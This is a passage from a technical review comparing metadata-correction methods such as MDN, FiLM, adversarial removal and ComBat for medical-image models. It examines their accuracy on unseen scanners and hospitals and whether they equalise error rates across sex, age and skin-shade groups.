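Dinsdale and colleagues used a simpler weighting that counts every dataset equally, however many scans it has. They had 5,508 training scans from UK Biobank, 813 from the OASIS study and 452 from the Whitehall II study. They trained on two of the datasets and tested on the third, so the test site was unseen. The table shows the average error in years.

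| Unseen dataset | Ordinary training | Equal weight per dataset | Equal weight and adversarial removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 5.71 | 4.56 | 3.38 |
| OASIS | 4.45 | 4.19 | 4.07 |
| Whitehall II | 4.71 | 4.56 | 4.60 |

Equal weighting reduced the error in all three cases. Adversarial removal made little further difference on OASIS or Whitehall II. It seems to have helped greatly on UK Biobank, but that result needs caution because the error of 3.38 and its standard deviation are identical to the figures for a network trained on all three datasets, including UK Biobank. Either training on 1,265 scans from elsewhere worked as well as adding more than 5,000 from UK Biobank, or the table contains an error.

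With all three datasets in training, a classifier could identify the scanner from the features 98% of the time under equal weighting alone, but only 34% of the time after adversarial removal, about the same as guessing (33%). Errors in predicted age barely changed, falling from 3.55 to 3.38 years on UK Biobank and from 2.62 to 2.56 on Whitehall II, and staying at 3.90 on OASIS. Dinsdale and colleagues also tried balancing the datasets by discarding scans until each had 452, but this made the predictions much worse, with or without adversarial removal.

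### Giving the network the metadata

The opposite strategy is to tell the network about the metadata and let it adapt. Garrido-Martínez, Garrido-López and colleagues (2026), in *Metadata Conditioning via Feature-Wise Linear Modulation for Multi-Domain 3D Abdominal Segmentation*, do this with a technique known as FiLM. A small network reads the metadata and computes a scale s and a shift t for each feature h, which becomes

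(1 + s)h + t

An MDN layer is a special case of this formula, with s equal to 0 and t equal to −xβ. MDN's shift has to cancel the part of each feature that the metadata predict, while FiLM learns whatever scale and shift make the predictions more accurate. If a site has many sick patients, FiLM can raise the predicted risk there. That is useful as long as the link between site and illness holds, but it becomes a shortcut when the link doesn't hold.

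Garrido-Martínez and colleagues tested FiLM on outlining the liver, spleen and kidneys in MRI scans, where the metadata carry little information about the correct outlines. They measured overlap with the correct outlines on a scale from 0 to 1. With U-Net, a standard segmentation network, FiLM raised the overlap from 0.901 to 0.906 on one dataset, from 0.905 to 0.921 on a second and from 0.887 to 0.908 on the two combined. With nnU-Net, which adapts its settings to each dataset, FiLM made almost no difference on the first dataset and lowered the overlap from 0.926 to 0.900 on the second. nnU-Net without FiLM outperformed U-Net with FiLM in all three cases, so the choice of network mattered more than the metadata.

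These results are limited evidence of how the method would perform at new hospitals, because the test scans came from the same datasets as the training scans. Only the first dataset had real metadata, which was the type of MRI sequence. For the others, Garrido-Martínez and colleagues used statistics of the image's brightness, which the network could in principle have computed from the image.

### Tests on unseen scanners

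The liver study by Pritha and colleagues is much stricter. The researchers predicted the stage of fibrosis, or scarring, from 460 MRI examinations on three scanners. In each round, they trained on two scanners and tested on the third. Their main measure, which they fixed before computing it for any model, is how often the model gives the sicker patient the higher score in pairs of patients from the same scanner who are at different stages. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Recognizing the scanner can't raise this value, because both patients in a pair come from the same one.

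An error in their software showed why such a test is necessary. They were also training a random forest on liver measurements, and in 115 examinations the software had placed its measuring grid outside the liver and set nearly all the measurements to zero. On the first two scanners, 74 of the 93 affected examinations came from patients with cirrhosis, the most severe stage, but none of the 22 on the third scanner did. A forest trained on the first two scanners could therefore learn that zeros mean cirrhosis, which would be wrong for all 22 affected examinations on the third.

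Ordinary cross-validation, with all three scanners in every training set, did not reveal the error. The forest's AUC for cirrhosis on the third scanner was 0.726 when that scanner was included in training, but 0.171, far below chance, when it was left out. After the researchers corrected the error, the AUC was 0.568 with the scanner in training and 0.519 without it. They then deliberately damaged the corrected measurements in 24 ways. The AUC in ordinary cross-validation changed by at most 0.013, while the AUC on an unseen scanner fell by as much as 0.090.

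Their main model, a deep network with no correction for scanner, scored 0.750 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.646 on unseen scanners. The forest dropped further, from 0.723 to 0.561. Three planned changes to the deep network were supposed to narrow the gap:

| Version of the deep network | Score on unseen scanners |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.646 |
| Adversarial removal of scanner | 0.640 |
| Random changes to image brightness, blur and noise in training | 0.609 |
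| Additional types of MRI image as input | 0.562 |

Adversarial removal made the scanner harder to identify from the features, lowering a classifier's accuracy from 84% to 71%, but it didn't improve the predictions (95% confidence interval for its effect, −0.034 to +0.023). Pritha and colleagues note that this agrees with theory, because removing scanner information from the features can't guarantee good predictions when the proportion of patients who are sick differs between scanners. They trained the scanner classifier on patients at all stages together, so the removal may also have erased some signs of fibrosis.

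ComBat, which shifts and rescales each scanner's features, did slightly better on the liver measurements. The average AUC on unseen scanners rose from 0.605 to 0.628 for the forest and from 0.606 to 0.638 for a logistic regression. The uncorrected deep network scored 0.627, and the researchers did not test whether the corrected models' small leads over it were more than chance. ComBat also needed a batch of unlabeled examinations from the new scanner before it could correct any of them.

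Adding labeled examinations from the new scanner to the training data helped more. With 40 of them, the forest's AUC for detecting substantial fibrosis on one scanner rose from 0.566 to 0.773. The gains on the other scanners were smaller.

Pritha and colleagues repeated the comparison on 25,853 microscope images of lymph nodes from four hospitals, using embeddings from three pretrained networks. Standardization by hospital subtracts each hospital's average from every feature, then divides by that hospital's spread. The subtraction is the same as residualizing on hospital, so this test is the closest of these to what an MDN layer does. The table gives the AUC for recognizing tumour tissue at a hospital that was not in the training data.

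| Pretrained network | Uncorrected | Standardized by hospital | ComBat |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (general photographs) | 0.877 | 0.872 | 0.876 |
| Phikon (tissue images) | 0.977 | 0.929 | 0.933 |
| Phikon-v2 (tissue images) | 0.957 | 0.925 | 0.921 |

Before standardization, a linear classifier could identify the hospital with an AUC of at least 0.978. Afterwards, it did no better than a classifier given no features. Yet tumour recognition at a new hospital stayed the same for one network and got worse for the other two. Neither correction accounted for the label, so both may have removed part of the tumour signal if the proportion of tumour tissue differed between hospitals. A label-adjusted correction might have done less damage.

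The study is limited because it used only three MRI scanners, one of which had been used in the earlier development of the deep network, and it didn't test MDN or its successors. Wang and colleagues' brain-network system had a more favourable result for regression. It beat its competitors at left-out sites by up to 10.3% in relative accuracy, though regression was only one of its components.

Domain generalization methods aim to perform well in settings absent from training. They are usually compared with ordinary training, which minimizes the average error on all the training data. Pritha and colleagues cite two large comparisons from 2021, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* and *WILDS*, for the finding that these methods rarely beat ordinary training when researchers choose the settings of every method fairly. Their own results fit that finding, since none of their six planned alternatives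 to the uncorrected deep network, including the forest and the three changes in the table, beat it on unseen scanners. The confidence intervals rule out an improvement of more than 0.023 for any of the six.

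## Does it make errors more equal across groups?

A hospital may also want to correct for sex or skin shade so that its model makes no more mistakes for one group than for another. MDN and its successors address this only indirectly. They are designed to produce features that don't reveal the group, but a network with such features can still have very different error rates across groups.

### Hidden groups and unequal errors

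Take two groups of 100 patients. In group A, 50 are sick, and in group B, 10 are. Suppose a correction removes every trace of the group from the features. A classifier that uses only those features then flags the same share of both groups as sick, say 30%. Even if it chooses as well as that limit allows, it makes these errors:

| Group | Sick | Flagged | Sick people missed | Healthy people flagged |
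|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 30 | 20 of 50 (40%) | 0 of 50 |
| B | 10 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 20 of 90 (22%) |

Another cut-off only moves the errors around. If the classifier flags half of each group, it can be right about everyone in A, but it wrongly flags 40 healthy people in B. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, give the general rule, which others had proved before them:

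e_A + e_B ≥ |π_A − π_B|

Here e is the share of a group that the model gets wrong, and π is the share that is sick. In the example, the two error rates must add up to at least 0.4.

Error rates can differ between groups even when disease rates are equal. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 patients, 50 of them sick, and the model flags 50 in each group. It could flag exactly the sick patients in A and a random 50 in B. Its predictions would then reveal nothing about a patient's group, but it would make no errors in A and misclassify about half of B.

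Within-label independence rules out both cases, because it gives the two groups the same error rates among the sick and among the healthy. But a positive result is then more likely to be correct in one group than in the other. Suppose the model finds 80% of the sick and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy in both groups of the first example. Then 40 of the 45 people it flags in A are sick (89%), compared with only 8 of 17 in B (47%).

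The label-adjusted regression in MDN aims at within-label independence but equalizes only averages, so error rates can still differ between groups.

### Gender classification from faces

Lu and colleagues tested MDN on 1,253 photographs of faces, 561 of women and 692 of men, each with a skin shade from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest). They took a network pretrained on ImageNet, a photograph collection in which most people have light skin, and trained it to classify gender, with shade as the metadata. The table gives its accuracy in percent, with women and men counting equally within each shade. The MDN column is for the version with MDN layers after the last convolutional layer and after the first fully connected layer.

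| Shade | Uncorrected | Batch normalization | Group normalization | MDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.2 | 96.6 | 95.6 | 96.2 |
| 2 | 94.5 | 95.7 | 95.6 | 96.2 |
| 3 | 94.9 | 95.2 | 95.1 | 96.4 |
| 4 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 94.6 | 95.7 |
| 5 | 93.3 | 93.8 | 93.3 | 95.1 |
| 6 | 87.6 | 88.5 | 89.0 | 91.0 |
| Gap between 1 and 6 | 7.6 | 8.1 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

MDN raised accuracy on the darkest shade from 87.6% to 91.0% and narrowed the accuracy gap between the lightest and darkest shades from 7.6 to 5.2 points. Accuracy was no lower on any shade than in the uncorrected network. Group normalization, which doesn't use information about skin shade, achieved about two fifths of the gain on the darkest faces, so some of MDN's benefit may come from steadier training.

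In relative terms, the inequality hardly changed. The uncorrected network's error rate was 2.6 times as high on the darkest faces as on the lightest (12.4% against 4.8%), and with MDN it was 2.4 times as high (9.0% against 3.8%). MDN reduced errors in every group, and the darkest faces improved most in absolute terms because they started with the highest error rate.

The features' dependence on shade fell for women, from a dcor² of 0.14 to 0.06, but rose for men, from 0.05 to 0.08. A correction that worked as intended should not have raised either value, though Lu and colleagues count it as a success that the two are now similar. Because they average women and men within each shade, their figures can't show whether the network improved for darker-skinned men.

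The 95% intervals for the darkest shade (87.6 ± 1.4 and 91.0 ± 0.9) don't overlap, but they come from repeated runs on the same photographs, so they don't include the uncertainty from having so few people. If a sixth of the faces have the darkest shade, the 3.4-point difference is about seven faces. The conditions also suited MDN, since a batch of 250 was about a quarter of the training images.

### Sex classification from children's brain scans

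Shah and colleagues compared how accurately a network classified the sex of boys and girls, using 10,686 brain scans from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development study, which recruited children aged nine and ten. The girls were further into puberty, averaging 2.2 on a five-point scale against 1.4 for the boys, so a network could partly infer sex from signs of puberty. Boys were the positive class, so the true positive rate is the share of boys the network classified correctly, and the true negative rate is the share of girls it classified correctly. The table gives the difference between the two rates, with its standard deviation across test folds.

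| Method | Accuracy | Boys correct | Girls correct | Difference | dcor², boys | dcor², girls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 86.86% | 85.4% | 88.3% | −0.029 ± 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.022 |
| Regression on pixels | 84.91% | 83.0% | 86.8% | −0.037 ± 0.059 | 0.017 | 0.024 |
| BR-Net (adversarial) | 81.63% | 80.3% | 83.0% | −0.027 ± 0.011 | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| MDN | 87.55% | 87.4% | 87.7% | −0.002 ± 0.084 | 0.033 | 0.062 |
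| P-MDN | 86.41% | 84.3% | 88.6% | −0.043 ± 0.030 | 0.003 | 0.011 |
| R-MDN | 85.08% | 85.0% | 85.2% | −0.002 ± 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.009 |

R-MDN almost eliminated the difference, from −0.029 to −0.002, and accuracy fell by 1.8 points. The difference shrank because the network misclassified roughly 160 more girls than the uncorrected network, but only about 25 more boys. Fairness researchers call it levelling down when groups become equal because the better-off group does worse. This may still be right here if the network's higher accuracy on girls came from a shortcut.

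Shah and colleagues could probably have equalized accuracy for boys and girls without a correction layer. The uncorrected network mistook boys for girls more often than the reverse, so a slightly lower cut-off for "boy" should bring accuracy for both to about 87%, above the 85% that R-MDN reached.

A deeper problem with the measure is that boys and girls are the labels in this task, not the groups that the metadata define. A network that relies on puberty would make most of its extra mistakes on boys who mature early and girls who mature late. Accuracy at each pubertal stage would show this, but Shah and colleagues don't report it.

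MDN's average difference was also −0.002, but its standard deviation was 0.084. The network often favoured one sex by several points in a single fold, and these differences cancelled out in the average. If they were roughly normally distributed, the typical gap in a fold was about 7 points with MDN, compared with 3 for the uncorrected network and 1.4 for R-MDN. A hospital would use one trained network, not the average of many, so MDN probably made the gap between the sexes worse in practice.

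The experiment also shows that equality of errors is only loosely tied to the amount of metadata in the features. P-MDN cut dcor² by at least half in both sexes, but the difference in error rates widened from 2.9 to 4.3 points. MDN with batches of 128 raised dcor² well above its level in the uncorrected network, yet the average difference in error rates disappeared.

### Is higher accuracy cheating?

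The uncorrected network, MDN and P-MDN were all more accurate than R-MDN. Shah and colleagues write that higher accuracy doesn't make a model better here, because the model "might be 'cheating' by looking at the confounder". That is possible, but without a further test, someone could use the same argument to excuse any loss of accuracy, including a loss caused by removing real differences between the sexes.

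Their supporting evidence is a map of the brain regions that most influenced the predictions. The cerebellum, which puberty affects more than any other region in this study, was among the top ten for the uncorrected network but not for R-MDN. But they also cite research finding that the cerebellum differs between boys and girls at this age, so a network that doesn't use it may lose a legitimate cue.

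A better test would match boys and girls by pubertal stage, as Zhao and colleagues did with a smaller group of adolescents. Puberty would then no longer predict sex, and a network that relied on it should lose accuracy. If R-MDN were more accurate on the matched children, that would support the claim that the network without it was using puberty as a shortcut. If R-MDN were still about two points less accurate, it had probably removed real signal. A stricter test would choose boys who are further into puberty than the girls, which would make the shortcut misleading. The dataset has more than 10,000 scans, which should provide enough children for at least the matched test.

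### Demographic information in medical images

Larger studies have examined whether removing demographic information makes a diagnostic model's errors more equal across groups. They used adversarial training and related methods, not MDN or its successors, so their results are more relevant to the regression layer's aim than to the layer itself.

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. They varied the method, the settings, the finding to detect and the attribute to protect (age, race, sex, or sex and race together). They mainly compared how often the networks missed disease in different groups. For an enlarged heart, ordinary networks' miss rates differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 80 or over and those aged 18 to 40.

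Adversarial removal of age closed that gap while keeping overall AUC about the same. So did a method that leaves the features alone and gives more weight in training to whichever group is doing worst. Networks whose features contained more information about an attribute also had larger gaps, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.82 in the five combinations of finding and attribute that Yang and colleagues single out. These correlations don't prove that the demographic information caused the gaps, since the networks also differed in other ways. For recognizing X-rays with no abnormality, networks with smaller gaps had larger differences between groups in how well predicted probabilities matched actual rates.

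*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) explains why results like these depend on the test data. It proves that removing sensitive information can't improve an ideal network's predictions on data like the training data. If the information adds nothing to the signs of disease, the network already ignores it. If it adds something, removing it makes predictions worse for as long as its link to disease holds. Removal can help only where that link has changed. A real network trained on limited data may pick up useless information, so the proof is less decisive in practice.

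Their 660 training runs on X-rays, skin photographs and retinal images fit the theory. When the test data resembled the training data, adversarial removal left accuracy unchanged or lowered it in both groups. They then altered one group's training images, dropped some of its training samples or corrupted its training labels, and tested on untouched data. Removal clearly helped that group only when they had altered its images and the group was easy to recognize. When the group was hard to recognize, removal lowered accuracy for everyone, perhaps because the same features contained information about both the group and the disease.

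Parikh and colleagues compared the two kinds of independence. To widen the difference in disease rates, they dropped half of the positive cases from the group with fewer. The table shows three of their seven tasks, one from Dutch census data and two from chest X-rays, with sex as the attribute. The calibration gap is the difference between groups in how far the average predicted risk is from the actual rate.

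| Task | Independence enforced | AUC for the task | AUC for identifying the group | Gap in error rates | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census | None | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| | Across all samples | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| | Within each label | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Fluid in the lungs | None | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| | Across all samples | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
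| | Within each label | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Enlarged heart | None | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| | Across all samples | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| | Within each label | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

On the census data, removing group information across all samples made the errors six times as unequal and badly damaged the predictions. Parikh and colleagues conclude that removing demographic information can create new bias, but on the X-rays, removing sex information across all samples halved the gap in error rates and lowered AUC by one point. Over all seven tasks, removal across all samples widened the gap in four and narrowed it in three, while within-label removal narrowed it in six. The exception was a dataset on crime in American communities, where one group had fewer than 80 communities.

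The uncorrected X-ray networks contained far more information about sex than the diagnosis required. If 30% of men and 15% of women have a disease, a perfect diagnosis identifies a patient's sex with an AUC of only 0.575, whereas sex could be identified from these networks with an AUC of 0.98. Removal also left sex far from completely hidden. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found benefits for the same reason, because the methods removed some but not all of the excess information.

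### Whether fairness survives at a new hospital

Yang and colleagues tested their Boston networks on X-rays from five other datasets, collected in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks with a higher AUC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUC elsewhere, but networks with smaller gaps between groups in Boston did not reliably have smaller gaps elsewhere. The researchers correlated the gaps in Boston with those on the new data for each of 16 combinations of finding and attribute. The correlation was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs across age groups, but −0.50 for collapsed lung across groups defined by both sex and race, meaning that networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger ones elsewhere. It was below 0.5 in half of the combinations, including five where it was negative.

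For example, one network was trained on Stanford X-rays to recognize those with no abnormality. At Stanford, the rates at which it wrongly labeled sick women and sick men healthy differed by only 0.1 percentage points. On the Boston X-rays, the difference was 3.2 points because the error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men.

Yang and colleagues then asked how a developer with data from only one hospital should choose among networks of similar accuracy. Across 42 combinations of new dataset, finding and attribute, choosing the networks whose features revealed least about the attribute led to smaller gaps on average than choosing those with the smallest gap in Boston. Adversarial removal also led to smaller gaps than the other training methods. This is the best evidence that removing demographic information from features can make errors more equal in new datasets. But the P-values,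 one of them below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, greatly overstate the certainty. Forty-two combinations can't produce a value that small however well they agree, so the test probably treated 1,000 random resamples of them as separate observations.

Experiments by Parikh and colleagues explain part of the difficulty. They trained models on data in which both groups had the same rate of positive cases, then tested them on data in which the rates increasingly differed. Models trained for independence from group across all samples lost that independence, and the difference in how often they flagged the two groups rose from 0.02 to 0.19. In models trained for independence within each label, the gap in error rates stayed small (0.05 at first and 0.03 at the end). That stability depends on sick patients in each group looking the same as before, and a new scanner can change how they look.

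A model's error rates across groups therefore need checking at each new hospital. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) gives the example of a general hospital adopting a system from a children's hospital. Adult anatomy and different disease rates may upset any balance the system had between groups. Comparing error rates requires expert diagnoses, which a new hospital often lacks. Such checks are also rare. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies, of which 27 tested a model at an outside centre and 11 compared groups of mothers. Five of those 11 found significant accuracy gaps of more than five points. None of the 78 had tested a remedy on new patients in a study planned in advance.

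### Attributes that carry real risk

Some attributes should inform a diagnosis. Breast cancer, for example, is far more common in women, so a model that ignored sex would overestimate men's risk or underestimate women's. Even Yang and colleagues, who favour removing shortcuts, say that a model should rely on an attribute as much as the attribute truly affects the disease, and no more. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) similarly separates valid links between demographics and disease from those caused by how researchers collected the data.

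It is hard to tell whether a link in a dataset reflects a real risk or a harmful shortcut. Race, for example, may predict a disease because it correlates with income or access to care, and that correlation varies between places and over time. A model that uses race may be accurate in one city and wrong in another. Jones and colleagues leave the judgment to experts on the disease, and Yang and colleagues leave it to the people who deploy the model. Regression can't make this judgment, because its coefficients look the same in both cases.

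A developer can remove an attribute from the image features and still use it for prediction, as in the semi-structured models of Rügamer and colleagues, which keep linear effects in a separate regression term. A hospital could inspect the coefficient for age and re-estimate it for its own patients without retraining the network. This only works for attributes that the hospital records, and it doesn't ensure equal error rates.

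Another reply, from Parikh and colleagues, is to remove only the group information that accurate prediction doesn't require. Within-label removal comes close to this, but it can hide differences in severity. If women tend to arrive at the hospital with more advanced disease than men, making the features of sick women and sick men alike gives a severe case in a woman the same value as a milder case in a man. A label that records severity would reduce the problem.

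They also warn that making groups look alike can mean treating similar patients differently. An MDN layer can do this even with two identical photographs. If one is recorded as shade 5 and the other as shade 6, the layer can give them different features, and the network may classify them differently.
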